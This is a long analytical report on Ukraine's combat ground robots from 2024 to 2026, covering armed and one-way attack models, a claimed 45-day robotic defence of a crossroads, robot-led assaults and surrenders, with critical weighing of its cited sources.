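Litnarovych (2025) reports that the brigade released footage on 10 December and said its Droid robots had stopped a carrier and broken up a night assault. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian armed UGV destroys Russian armored vehicle* reported that the robot had "neutralised" both the vehicle and the infantry with it. The brigade's image is dated 9 December, so the two reports may describe different fights, though they are very similar. DevDroid called it the first documented case of a ground robot destroying armour in combat, but razomua.media's *Ukrainian ground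 robot destroys Russian MT-LB in combat* notes that the carrier kept moving for some time after the robot opened fire. The videos are good evidence that a robot fired on an MT-LB at very close range, but weaker evidence that it destroyed the vehicle.

In July 2026, Russian aerial reconnaissance spotted two small tracked robots with machine guns in the Zaporizhzhia region, and Russian forces repelled their attack, according to BFM.ru's *ВС РФ отразили атаку украинских наземных роботов в Запорожской области* (2026). This account comes only from the Russian side, but Ukrainian units and manufacturers seldom publicise such defeats.

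### The armed models

DevDroid's Droid TW 12.7 has the longest record among the gun-carrying models. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports the 3rd Army Corps' claim that the robot defended an intersection for 45 days in summer 2025, with an operator about 10 kilometres away. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* describes the robot's role as reconnaissance and combat at the front line.

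According to razomua.media, the Droid can travel up to 25 kilometres at about 7 km/h and can be controlled over Starlink, the mobile network or mesh radio. The same report puts its maximum firing distance at roughly one kilometre. Poritskyi told 24 Канал that aimed fire reaches about one and a half kilometres and that the bullets are effective up to two in open country. These figures may not be comparable, but if the limit is one kilometre, a robot two kilometres from the Russians would have to move about a kilometre closer before it could fire.

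The Defence Ministry has also approved the Zmiy Droid 12.7, an armoured strike and reconnaissance robot that two Ukrainian companies developed together, according to the ministry's *Ukraine’s ground robot fleet expands*. This approval, called codification, lets the armed forces use a model and order it through official channels, but it doesn't mean that the model has been used in combat.

Other robots carry rifles, which are lighter than machine guns but have a shorter range. The Ukrainian company Roboneers mounted two AK-74 rifles side by side in its ShaBlya K-2 turret to give infantry denser covering fire at close range. The turret has completed codification, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new remote turret trades heavy machine gun for twin AK-74s*. In August 2026, Ukrainian units began testing robots with Kalashnikov rifles in combat conditions, РБК-Україна reported. The developers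 built the prototype in less than six months, according to Тексти.org.ua's *Сили оборони випробовують нові наземні дрони з двома автоматами* (2026). It is unclear whether these robots use the K-2 turret.

The Protector is much larger and can carry 700 kilograms. Its maker has published a photograph of it with a Tavriia-12.7 machine-gun station, but this does not prove that the armed version has seen combat. The T-700 Browning can carry the same weight and has a heavy and a light machine gun. An even larger robot, the Vatag, appeared at a Brave1 exhibition in 2025 with a 25-millimetre cannon. These robots could carry far more ammunition than a Droid, but they are easier for a drone pilot to see.

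Litnarovych writes in *Ukraine’s New Robot Fires Grenades Without Seeing the Target* that two developers announced the ARDAL robot with an Mk 19 in February 2026. The Spider can carry machine guns or grenade launchers and was still going through codification when dev.ua described it in *Ukraine has developed a Spider NRC with machine guns and grenade launchers*.

| Model | Weapon | Role | Status | Source |
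|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droid TW 12.7 | 12.7 mm machine gun | Fire support and defence | Used in combat | Euromaidan Press |
| Droid TW 7.62 | 7.62 mm machine gun | Fire support | Used in combat | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Liut | 7.62 mm machine gun | Fire support | Used in combat | Euromaidan Press |
| Zmiy Droid 12.7 | 12.7 mm machine gun | Strike and reconnaissance | Codified | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence |
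| ShaBlya K-2 (turret only) | Two AK-74 rifles | Close cover for infantry | Codified | Euromaidan Press |
| Robot with two rifles | Two Kalashnikovs | Strike | Tested at the front from August 2026 | Тексти.org.ua |
| Protector | 12.7 mm machine gun | Heavier fire support | Shown by its maker | Ukrainska Pravda |
| ARDAL | Mk 19 grenade launcher | Fire from behind cover | Announced | Litnarovych |
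| Spider | Machine guns or grenade launchers | Fire support | In codification | dev.ua |
| Hyena | About 20 kg of explosives | One-way attack | Used in combat | The Jerusalem Post |

The table omits the Zmii Mini Strike, which has a similar name to the Zmiy Droid, because the Mini Strike's weapon and status are too unclear. There seems to be no reliable public information about the Marsianin-2, including its maker, unit, weapon, role, means of control and first use.

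### One-way attack robots

A one-way attack robot avoids most of the problems that come with a gun. It has no recoil and no ammunition to run out of, and it doesn't matter if the explosion gives away its position. The operator only has to get it to the target once. NC13 sends its Hyenas against dugouts or into the path of a Russian advance. "Chimera", the unit's mechanic, told Reuters that such a robot carries 20 kilograms of explosives, several times what a typical FPV drone can lift.

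Some robots carry large explosive loads. In January 2026 the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot with 12 anti-tank mines attacking Russian troops sheltering in a building, according to the Lowy Institute. NC13 also loaded three bombs onto a trailer, pulled it onto a bridge the Russians used for supplies and blew it up, Bar said.

The K2 Brigade uses battery-powered robots to attack Russian positions and hideouts. Unlike buzzing aerial drones, the robots give no audible warning, according to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. They make some noise when rolling over rubble, but their electric motors are much quieter than propellers.

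The drawback is that robots can be destroyed on the way to their target. In January, NC13 drove one 20 kilometres over difficult ground while Russian FPV drones tried to hit it. Ukrainian infantry occupied the area after the explosion, according to ArmyInform's *Total sweep* (2026). The 5th Assault Brigade also uses a cargo robot for one-way attacks. An operator called Nakypilo told razomua.media that some of the brigade's robots were lost on their first trip, while others had completed dozens of missions. Sending many robots together doesn't guarantee that any will arrive. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones stopped the group of 28 near Lyman.

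Ukrainian units have started carrying some attack robots by air over the most dangerous ground. In September, the Third Army Corps said that bomber drones had carried one-way attack robots more than 10 kilometres into Russian-held territory in the Donetsk region, in an operation called "Vivaldi". The corps called this the first such landing, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service in *Украина впервые применила боевых роботов против российской армии в Донбассе* (2026). In November, Ukrainian marines delivered an attack robot by air to the Russian-occupied left bank of the Dnipro for the first time, РБК-Україна reported.

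Using a bomber drone to deliver a robot carrying explosives makes sense mainly when the robot can reach places a dropped bomb cannot, such as inside a building or under a concrete roof. Otherwise, the drone could drop the explosives itself. The robot also needs a working control link after it lands, and it must be light enough for the drone to lift, which limits how much explosive it can carry.

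## Holding a position with a robot

A robot may need to survive for only a few hours to ambush a patrol or pin down one attack, but guarding a place for weeks is harder. The best-known claim that a ground robot has done this comes from the Third Army Corps. It says a Droid TW 12.7, DevDroid's tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, kept Russian troops from getting past a road intersection for 45 days in 2025, with no infantry at the position.

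### The 45-day defence

The robot belonged to NC13, the corps's strike-robot unit. It guarded a crossroads in a settlement where an infantry squad had stood before, according to *Ukraine Machine Gun Mounted Robot Held Trench Position Alone For 1.5 Months* (Low, 2025). Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* summarises an interview with DevDroid in which NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych ("Makar"), described the routine. Each day the robot drove to its forward position to watch for Russian troops and fire on them, and each evening it withdrew to a covered location.

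Aerial drones did much of the surveillance. A corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that the drones watched the area continuously and reported movement in real time. Once the unit confirmed a threat, the operator, about 10 kilometres away, received a signal and opened fire. Requests for fire came from a command and observation post in the area, Zinkevych said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. The main aim was to suppress the Russians and discourage them from advancing.

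Every two days the robot drove back to a crew sheltering about 4 kilometres from the line of contact, who serviced and reloaded the gun and charged the battery. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought extra batteries with its own money. The Droid covers 4 kilometres in a little over half an hour at its speed of about 7 km/h, so each service kept it away for about five hours at first and three later. The crew may have done the work at night, when the robot was off duty. Either way, "45 straight days" means 45 daily shifts in a row, with the robot leaving the crossroads between them.

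Ammunition also limited how much the robot could fire. Euromaidan Press gives the Droid's capacity as 300 rounds, while Mezha gives 420. If the crew reloaded it only at the two-day services, it had about 23 full loads in 45 days, or 6,900 to 9,660 rounds. A Browning firing continuously would use that up in 14 to 19 minutes. The spokesperson's "constant adversary attack" and Zinkevych's claim that the robot "constantly suppressed" the Russians therefore can't mean constant shooting. Occasional bursts at small groups would fit the ammunition supply and might be enough to keep people off a road.

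In ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), the corps says that the Russians never infiltrated or seized the position and that the defenders lost nobody. Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*, adds that the Russians tried several times to destroy the robot and failed. Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, retelling a report in The Telegraph, states that nothing ever hit the robot and that the Russians never realised they were facing a machine. Both accounts can be true if the Russians fired at what they took for a machine-gun crew. None of these reports gives the number of attacks or the number of Russians the robot killed.

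It is also unclear whether the robot guarded a single place. Zinkevych told Business Insider that it went to several positions during the 45 days, each time at the observation post's request. These could have been different firing points around the same crossroads. If they were further apart, the robot was working more like mobile fire support and must have been away from the crossroads for part of the time.

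| Claim | Who vouches for it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| No Russian breakthrough in 45 days | Corps spokesperson | Washington Technology |
| Operator about 10 km away, drones always overhead | Corps spokesperson | Washington Technology |
| No Ukrainian losses | The corps | ArmyInform |
| Forward by day, under cover in the evening | Zinkevych, interviewed by the manufacturer | Defence Leaders |
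| Service every two days, several positions | Zinkevych | Business Insider |
| Never hit, never recognised as a robot | The Telegraph, without a named source | Nasha Niva |
| The robot fired its gun | The corps's own video | Business Insider |

Apart from the unattributed claim in The Telegraph's report, everything in the table comes from the corps or the unit's commander. The video shows the robot shooting at something outside the frame, which proves that the gun worked but is little evidence of a six-week defence. No independent observer seems to have watched the crossroads, and there is no Russian account of it. But the basic story changed little from November 2025 to May 2026, and it includes awkward details such as the long maintenance sessions and the shortage of batteries.

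### Where and when it happened

The reports do not name the settlement. According to Kohanets, the corps marked a year on the Lyman front in June 2026, so the crossroads was probably in that sector.

Published dates for the defence conflict. The spokesperson told Washington Technology in 2026 that it took place "last summer", but Business Insider dates it to December 2025, and Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) dates it to late 2025.

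December can't be right. Khomenko cites reports from 15 November that already describe the month and a half as over. Zinkevych also spoke of it in the past tense in an early December interview with dev.ua, *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky* (2025). The later date probably comes from the corps's video, which appeared on 22 December, according to Ukranews' *AFU ground drone with machine gun holds position*.

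Zinkevych told Tucha that the robot's 45 days of duty came before his platoon became a company, which the corps announced on 2 September 2025. If he remembered the order correctly, the robot began its duty by about 20 July.

Summer 2025 is the best-supported date for the defence, which puts it before the large increase in robot missions in 2026. However, Nasha Niva says the robot was especially useful in fog, rain and snow, and it doesn't snow on the Lyman front in July or August. The Telegraph may have mixed in details from a later deployment.

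### Three things "holding" can mean

An army can hold ground by denying it, which means firing on anyone who tries to cross or use it. It can also watch the ground, so that commanders know whether anyone has entered. Or it can occupy the ground with infantry, who live there, search cellars, question strangers, take prisoners and keep fighting if their radio fails.

The 45-day case is mainly evidence of area denial. The robot's gun covered a place the Russians wanted to pass through, and the corps says they didn't get through.

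The robot's cameras and the drones overhead kept watch together. If The Telegraph is right about the weather, their watch can't have been as continuous as the spokesperson said, because Nasha Niva writes that the Russians tried to slip through when aerial drones could not see. A soldier crawling through a garden 100 metres to one side could also have stayed outside the gun camera's narrow view. The claim that nobody infiltrated is therefore weaker than the claim that nobody broke through, since a failed rush across a road is easy to see, but someone has to search the houses to rule out infiltration.

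Zinkevych told Business Insider that "only the UGV system was present" at the position, which he considered the main achievement. But a robot with a machine gun can't open a cellar door or check the identity of someone in civilian clothes.

A gun on a ground robot can also be used when fog grounds drones. When the 5th Assault Brigade fought an MT-LB armoured carrier, on 10 December 2025 according to NV, the fog was so thick that FPV drones could not fly and thermal cameras showed only white. The brigade had put a Droid on the road because it expected the Russians to attempt an advance in that weather. The robot did not need to see far, since the carrier had to come along the road. This was the simplest form of denial, and it lasted for one fight.

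### The people the position still needed

The corps called the defence "Ukraine's first fully robotic defensive operation of a position". That description fits only the crossroads itself, because the operation also needed an operator, a service crew, drone pilots and the observation post that requested fire. None of the reports gives the total number of people involved.

Estimates of how many soldiers the robot replaced are small. Nasha Niva gives three to six, and Zinkevych told dev.ua that a Browning normally has a crew of three or four. With an operator, two or three mechanics and a drone crew working in shifts, the robot could easily have needed as many people as it replaced. As on supply runs, the main gain was that people worked several kilometres further back.

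The work also takes training. The corps's officials told Washington Technology that a good drone pilot can't run a ground-robot operation without preparation, because the terrain presents too many obstacles. They also said that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition. One solution, they said, is to give each robot two to four batteries, although someone still has to swap them.

A unit that holds a position with a robot also needs a plan for losing it. If a drone had destroyed the Droid during an attack, a spare kept with the service crew would have taken more than half an hour to drive 4 kilometres to the position. In that time, Russian infantry walking at 4 km/h could have covered over two kilometres. Drones or artillery would have had to stop them until the spare arrived, or Ukrainian infantry would have had to go in. The published accounts do not describe any such backup, though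 the observation post suggests that other Ukrainian forces were in the area. Zinkevych called risking a life "for a piece of metal" unacceptable, so the unit would not have sent anyone to fetch the wreck.

### Cases from 2026

Noone says Ukraine's use of ground robots to hold and retake positions accelerated in the six months to September 2026, but he doesn't say how many positions were involved. He gives the example of a short fight north of Dobropillia, where five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and settled into a few small buildings. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns.

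Other robots, such as Disney Squad's Droid in March and the one NC13 used alongside attack drones, helped stop individual attacks. In all these cases, the robots denied ground for minutes or hours.

In *Rise of the machines* (Harding, 2026), Bob Seely, a former British soldier and member of parliament who has visited Ukraine several times, says the Ukrainians have largely replaced trench warfare with "zonal defence", in which air and ground drones together repel an attack. Several machines can cover such a zone in turn, so no single robot has to stay at one crossroads for weeks, and a breakdown matters less. Seely gives no figures, however, and soldiers still hold positions in many places, so "largely" is hard to check.

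There seems to be no public account from 2026 of a robot guarding one position for as long as the Droid did. Secrecy could explain some of this, because the 45-day defence became public only in November 2025, more than two months after its probable end. But robots also tend not to last long. In April, The New York Times' *Shorts on Troops Ukraine is Turning To Robots to Help Out* (2026) reported that most stay in action for about 24 hours before the battery dies or the Russians find and destroy them. At that rate, a position would need a fresh or recharged robot every day. The Droid was an exception, because it went twice as long between services and survived for more than six weeks. Combat also makes up only 2% of the robot tasks in the Droid's brigade, by Bidochko's count, and defending positions is only part of that.

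### Can robots hold ground?

Most doubts about robots holding ground concern their connection to the operator, the terrain or the work that follows the shooting. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, whom Noone interviewed, worries about the connection. Noone writes that Ukraine's progress will last only while operators can stay connected to their robots, and that "all bets are off" if Russia and China find a cheaper way to block Starlink. Losing the connection matters more for a defended position than for a supply run. Unlike a soldier whose radio fails, a remotely controlled gun cannot fire until somebody restores the connection.

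We can learn little from the 45-day defence about how a robot would cope with a determined attempt to cut its control link. The accounts mention no long interruption, which is encouraging, but if the Russians really thought they were facing a human machine-gun crew, they had no reason to look for a control signal to jam. Future robots may not have that advantage, because the corps has published the video and Russian units now know that a machine gun in a tree line may be remotely controlled.

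RAND's commentary stresses that infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that stop wheels and tracks, and that "not all enemy strongpoints are built at the end of paved driveways". The crossroads is weak evidence against this, because it suited a robot about as well as any position could. Roads led to it, the gun probably had clear lines of fire along them, and the Russians had to come into the open to cross. A wood or a row of ruined houses would have been much harder to defend.

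In the Atlantic Council piece, the journalist David Kirichenko argues that soldiers are needed to clear and hold terrain when small Russian groups infiltrate Ukrainian positions and push into towns. He cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who says robots already allow the army to take people off the front line but can't yet replace them on a large scale. The fight near Dobropillia weakens Kirichenko's argument a little, because drones and robots dealt with five infiltrators in buildings without any troops. But the Ukrainians knew where those men were, and someone would still have had to check for others. The Jerusalem Post also notes that robots can't clear a building or a trench the way an infantry team can.

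*Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (Melkozerova, 2026) cites the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, as saying that robots are very vulnerable to aerial drones. The Droid apparently avoided them for 45 days in 2025. In November 2026, Russian drones stopped all 28 robots in the attack that Axe described. The two results are compatible because a robot waiting under cover is harder to find than a moving column, but they don't suggest that a stationary robot would be as safe now as in 2025.

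The commanders who promote ground robots also accept that robots can't fully replace infantry, which is close to what Kirichenko and RAND say. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, calls replacing infantrymen with ground robots the next "revolution" in warfare. He told Reuters that infantry now does just 10% of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. Yet he expects infantry to survive as an "elite specialized force" for jobs robots can't do (Low, 2026). Zinkevych told dev.ua that technology could take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks, but that robots would never replace him completely, because territory counts as "ours" where there are infantrymen.

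The commanders and RAND differ mainly over how much work robots will leave for the infantry, and the defence of the crossroads gives the commanders' view some support. Holding a known position for weeks and firing at anyone who approaches is among the most dangerous jobs an infantryman has. If the corps's account is accurate, a robot did that job without a Ukrainian death. RAND's view that robots will mostly support infantry looks too cautious for that job, but one success on favourable ground is weak evidence for the 80% figure.

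After NC13's robots took a Russian position in the summer of 2025, infantry moved in within 15 minutes, Zinkevych said in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025). According to The New York Times, soldiers normally follow to hold a trench that unmanned systems have cleared, or at least to change the batteries.

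## Attacks made without infantry

In an attack without infantry, aerial drones and ground robots replace the assault group, at least until someone has to enter the position. Ukrainian forces have announced only a handful of these attacks since December 2024, and most details come from the units that carried them out. Only Russian channels have reported the largest attack, near Lyman in November 2026.

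### The order of an attack

Camera drones usually go first, to count the soldiers in a position and find out which entrances they use. FPV and bomber drones then strike the position, especially any weapon that could stop a slow robot. Drones had watched a building in Kupiansk thoroughly before robots attacked it in February 2026, according to Charter 97's *Charter Robots Storm Russian Troops' Position In Kupyansk* (2026).

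Small drones rarely carry enough explosive to collapse a good dugout, so one-way attack robots follow with larger charges. Armed robots cover the approach and fire at anyone who comes out. The surviving Russians may then surrender. Otherwise the crews keep attacking until nobody moves, or soldiers come forward to occupy the position.

The robots have to set off long before the drones that strike ahead of them. At 8 km/h, a robot takes 75 minutes to cover 10 kilometres, while an FPV drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes. Russian drone crews therefore have 75 minutes to spot the robots.

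Some units use the same robot to fire on a position and then blow it up. Mukhina (2026) reports in *New Vivaldi tactic* that the Third Army Corps sent out robots carrying two Bullspike grenade launchers each. The robots fired at Russian positions, then drove into the shelters and exploded, so the launchers did not need reloading.

### Khartiia's attack in December 2024

The National Guard's Khartiia Brigade said it carried out its first fully robotic operation in early December 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*. The attack took place near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive* describes dozens of robotic systems with machine guns, and ground robots that laid and cleared mines.

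The Wall Street Journal later watched the brigade's footage. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* summarises the newspaper's account but dates the attack a year too late. It lists 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots, so the "dozens" may include aircraft. Russian FPV drones attacked the robots and nearly destroyed one, which fired back at the Russian line with its machine gun. Ukraine took the position, and soldiers who went in to secure it found Russian bodies.

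### The position Zelensky announced

On 13 April 2026, the President of Ukraine said that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. He said the Russians had surrendered and Ukraine had lost nobody. He didn't say where or when this happened, and some reports treated it as a new event. In July, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine put armed robot on Russian-held ground. Naval drone was landing craft* (2026) still dated the capture to April.

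The Third Army Corps gave details of the attack two days after Zelensky's speech, and NV's *3rd Army Corps reveals details of world's first all-drone assault* dates the assault to summer 2025. Newswav's *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian assault using only unmanned robots, says Zelensky* also links the speech to an attack by the 3rd Assault Brigade in the Kharkiv region in 2025, which used FPV drones and one-way attack robots. 404 Media suggested that Zelensky meant Khartiia's operation, but the account of that battle mentions no surrender.

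The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in August that the brigade's attack took place in July. Pilots sent an FPV drone into a Russian trench, and a ground robot fired a rocket and broadcast a message. The Russians were taken prisoner.

*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites experts who called the president's statement mainly a PR move. The timing supports their view, because he announced the attack about nine months after it happened, in a speech for Defence Industry Workers' Day. The Inquirer had reported the attack long before the speech, so the PR motive is no reason to doubt that it happened. But Khartiia's machines had already fought for a position in 2024, so the main novelty was the capture of prisoners. Ukraine used no infantry in the assault itself, but infantry moved in within 15 minutes.

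### The building in Kupiansk

Ukraine began pushing Russian troops out of Kupiansk in December 2025, but small groups stayed in the centre, according to Gwara Media, a Kharkiv news outlet. In February 2026 a company from Lava, an unmanned-systems unit of the Khartiia Corps, attacked ten Russian soldiers holding a high-rise building.

Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* reports that the regiment used a TOR-800 ground robot with strike drones and drones packed with explosives. The robot apparently carried six rocket-propelled flamethrowers. These weapons fire rockets with thermobaric warheads, whose blast is especially deadly in enclosed rooms. The corps said the attack killed all ten Russian soldiers and destroyed the strongpoint and an ammunition store.

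The February and May reports describe the same operation. Khartiia published its video on 1 May, and Kohanets then wrote in *Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Becoming Battlefield Platforms* that National Guard troops had cleared a position near Kupiansk in early May. The place, the force and the absence of soldiers all match, and Militarnyi, Gwara Media and Charter 97 date the attack to February.

UNITED24 Media reports "around 10" dead. No soldiers were there to count bodies, so the figure presumably came from drone video. The corps also acknowledged that dozens of its people, at least two for every Russian in the building, had worked on the operation as planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers.

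Khartiia said its units could now enter the cleared ground, so the attack prepared the way for infantry. But it did not clear the city, and Gwara Media wrote on 1 May that Russian groups had remained in the centre until then.

### Attacks by two or three robots

In May 2026, the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026). One drew the Russians' attention while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to a shelter, 15 times the load of a Hyena, NC13's one-way attack robot. A decoy makes sense when Russian drones attack the first robot they see, but it puts an extra machine at risk to deliver one charge.

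The attack on the five-man squad near Dobropillia was also small. razomua.media describes what is almost certainly the same fight and identifies the unit as the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment. The regiment's "technology group" attacked two buildings with at least two Droid TW 12.7 robots, a bomber drone and an FPV drone. Noone counts three aerial drones, so the third may have been a camera drone. Both accounts say five Russians died.

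Noone writes that the Russians never heard the robots that killed them. He must mean that they didn't hear the robots approach, because a heavy machine gun is loud. The robots also had an easier route than in most attacks. The Russian squad had slipped behind Ukrainian lines, so the robots could reach it without crossing the front.

### The landing on the Kinburn Spit

On 25 June 2026 the 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade used several unmanned boats to land ground robots armed with guns on the Kinburn Spit, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Just Organized The First All-Robot D-Day* (2026). The spit is a strip of Russian-occupied land on the Black Sea, south of Mykolaiv. The brigade's video, filmed from a boat, a robot and an aerial drone, shows a robot firing on a Russian installation.

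Noone identifies the robot as an ARK-1 and dates the landing to July, when the first reports appeared. He says the outcome is unclear. Trench Art describes the landing as probably more of an experiment than a serious military operation, and says the terrain favoured the attackers.

The landing is good evidence that a boat can put a working robot ashore. There is no sign that the robots captured anything, and they could not have stayed long unless more boats brought batteries and ammunition.

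### Operation Vivaldi

The Vivaldi counter-offensive was much larger, but infantry took part in it. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* that the Third Army Corps fought it near Lyman between March and October 2026 and pushed two Russian armies back across the Zherebets River. He calls it "a classic combined arms op, with a robotic twist".

Corps commander Andrii Biletskyi said aerial drones and ground robots worked ahead of the infantry, according to Тексти.org.ua's *Десант НРК-камікадзе на 10 км у тил росіян* (2026). Artillery also took part. In *Залізо замість людей*, Tymofieiev (2026) calls Vivaldi the first full-scale offensive by robots and drones in modern war, but that description omits the soldiers who followed them.

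The robots' most useful job before the assaults may have been clearing mines. Tymofieiev writes that they opened 30 kilometres of routes towards the village of Shandryholove in two nights, and that ordinary engineer companies would have needed a week. Assuming ten hours of darkness a night, that is 1.5 km/h, a believable pace for several robots working at once. Ukrinform's *Third Army Corps uses ground robots for mine clearance and assault support* (2026) calls the corps the first Ukrainian unit to use robots in these roles during the offensive, but Khartiia had reported robots clearing mines in an attack in 2024.

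The corps also used heavy bomber drones to carry one-way attack robots over the front. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* describes the first attempt, in which pilots dropped two robots 15 kilometres beyond the front line. The Russians noticed them moving and destroyed both. Later that day the unit dropped two more in the same area, which reached and destroyed a place where Russian troops stopped to rest and regroup.

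Zinkevych, NC13's commander, says about 80% of his unit's robot operations succeed. He doesn't define success, and only half the robots dropped on that first day reached their target. He also says that one robot killed two Russian soldiers and wounded four, and that the death of a single soldier led the Russians to cancel a mechanised assault. NC13 could hardly know why they cancelled it unless it had intercepted Russian communications.

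The evidence that the flights took place is better. In July, a Russian video showed a Ukrainian bomber drone carrying a robot loaded with explosives, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Just Carried Out The First All-Robot Air Assault*. The Russians had no reason to invent the flight, but Trench Art could not say whether the robot hit anything.

The 3rd Assault Brigade also turned two old armoured personnel carriers into remote-controlled bombs and sent them into the Russian rear at Nove and Katerynivka, according to NV's *Ukrainian troops turn old APCs into unmanned bombs to breach Russian defenses* (2026).

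The size of the recaptured area depends on what is counted. By 21 September the corps said it had regained control of 125 square kilometres, of which it described only 50 as de-occupied. The rest was probably contested ground that Russian groups had infiltrated. In early October, Tucha gave a total of 176 square kilometres and at least 250 prisoners. Радио Свобода's *Украинский Третий армейский корпус сообщил о новых успехах под Лиманом* reports that the corps claimed to have liberated more than 100 square kilometres, while Axe gives 34 square miles (about 88 square kilometres). The lower figures may leave out the contested ground.

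On 9 September, the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, said in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2026) that further public information would probably reveal the full extent of the gains over time. No published figure separates the robots' contribution from that of aircraft, artillery and infantry. Biletskyi said robots met up to 80% of the infantry's needs at the front, by which he meant supplies, ammunition and evacuation. Transport was probably the robots' largest contribution, even in this offensive.

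### The 28 robots near Lyman

On 6 November 2026, Ukrainian media reported on Russian Telegram posts about an attack by 28 robots from the Third Army Corps. According to Defense Express, the Russians listed two robots with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two AT-4 anti-tank launchers each (36 rounds in total), and eight one-way attack robots. 24 Канал says the attack took place near the Chornyi Zherebets river and targeted Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division.

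According to 24 Канал, the Russian channels said reconnaissance spotted the robots, then FPV drones and drones dropping munitions stopped them. The reported explanation does not include jamming or mines. The channels still called the attack an alarm bell because Ukraine was now using ground robots as a strike force.

The corps does not seem to have confirmed the attack. 24 Канал's longer article presents it as fact, but quotes no Ukrainian officer, and its account comes from Igal Levin, an Israeli military commentator who had been reading the Russian posts. Several Ukrainian outlets repeated the story, but they don't count as a second source.

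An attack of this kind is believable. The Russian posts called it the largest fight with ground robots ever recorded on video, so footage exists, and the corps had used robots with pairs of grenade launchers in the same sector a few weeks earlier. The exact number is less certain, because video from several drones can show the same robot twice. If all 28 moved at once, they probably needed at least 28 drivers and as many working control links.

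Wrecks alone would not prove that the attack was repelled, because eight of the robots were supposed to blow up. If the 18 with anti-tank launchers were also meant to explode after firing, as in Vivaldi, only two were likely to return. But the corps publicises its successes, so its silence about this attack suggests that the robots did not take the position.

Axe accepts that Russian drones defeated the assault but argues that the next 28 robots might get through. That could happen if Russian crews ran short of drones or noticed the robots too late, though late detection is less likely when more robots travel in one group. Khartiia's attack came almost two years earlier, although 24 Канал calls this one the first assault by robots alone.

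### Surrendering to a robot

Ukraine arranged for Russian soldiers to surrender to aerial drones before it used ground robots for this. According to 404 Media, a soldier could text a programme called "I Want to Live" to arrange a time. A drone then met the soldier, who followed it away from the front with raised hands. Ukraine's armed forces published video instructions.

Soldiers under attack by a ground robot can't arrange a surrender in advance. The robot can play a message through a loudspeaker, as one did in July 2025, and they can answer by coming out unarmed with their hands up. An operator who sees this has to stop firing, because the laws of war forbid attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. Poor video makes the gesture harder to recognise, but a drone overhead gives the crew a second view. Someone must also show the prisoners which way to walk, and soldiers have to meet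 them and search them for weapons, because a robot cannot.

The only surrender to ground robots with a reasonably detailed public account took place during the July 2025 attack. dev.ua credits NC13 as the first in the world to take prisoners this way. RBC-Ukraine also mentions prisoners taken by robots but describes no separate case. Tymofieiev says hundreds of Russians surrendered during Vivaldi, some in whole units. None of the reports gives the number who surrendered to a machine.

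Deaths are more common than surrenders in accounts of these attacks. Soldiers found bodies near Lyptsi, and the units reported ten dead in Kupiansk and five near Dobropillia. It is unclear whether anyone there tried to surrender or had a chance to.

### What the robots leave to infantry

The table shows what happened after each attack. It leaves out Vivaldi, in which infantry fought throughout.

| Attack | Machines | Reported result | Soldiers afterwards | Source |
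|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | 50 aerial drones, unknown number of robots | Position taken | Went in to secure it | 404 Media |
| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | FPV drones and ground robots | Position and prisoners taken | Moved in within 15 minutes | The Philadelphia Inquirer; Liuksikov for the soldiers |
| Kupiansk, February 2026 | TOR-800 robot and several kinds of drone | About 10 killed, strongpoint destroyed | Able to enter, according to Khartiia | Gwara Media |
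| 100th Brigade, May 2026 | Three robots | Charge delivered to a shelter | Not reported | 24 Канал |
| Kinburn Spit, June 2026 | Boats, armed robots and an aerial drone | Robot fired on an installation | None reported | Trench Art |
| Near Dobropillia, summer 2026 | At least two robots, two or three drones | Five killed | Not reported | razomua.media |
| Near Lyman, reported November 2026 | 28 robots | Repelled, according to Russian channels | None reported | Defense Express |

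In the two cases where reports clearly say that Ukraine took a position, soldiers went in afterwards to search it. The machines had spared them the most dangerous part of the attack, crossing open ground towards defenders who were still firing.

Infantry clears a trench by moving along it and checking every bend and dugout, because one survivor with a rifle can kill the people who come later. A robot built to carry hundreds of kilograms is generally too wide to drive along the trench. It can fire in from the edge or explode at an entrance, but its operator may not see who is round the next bend.

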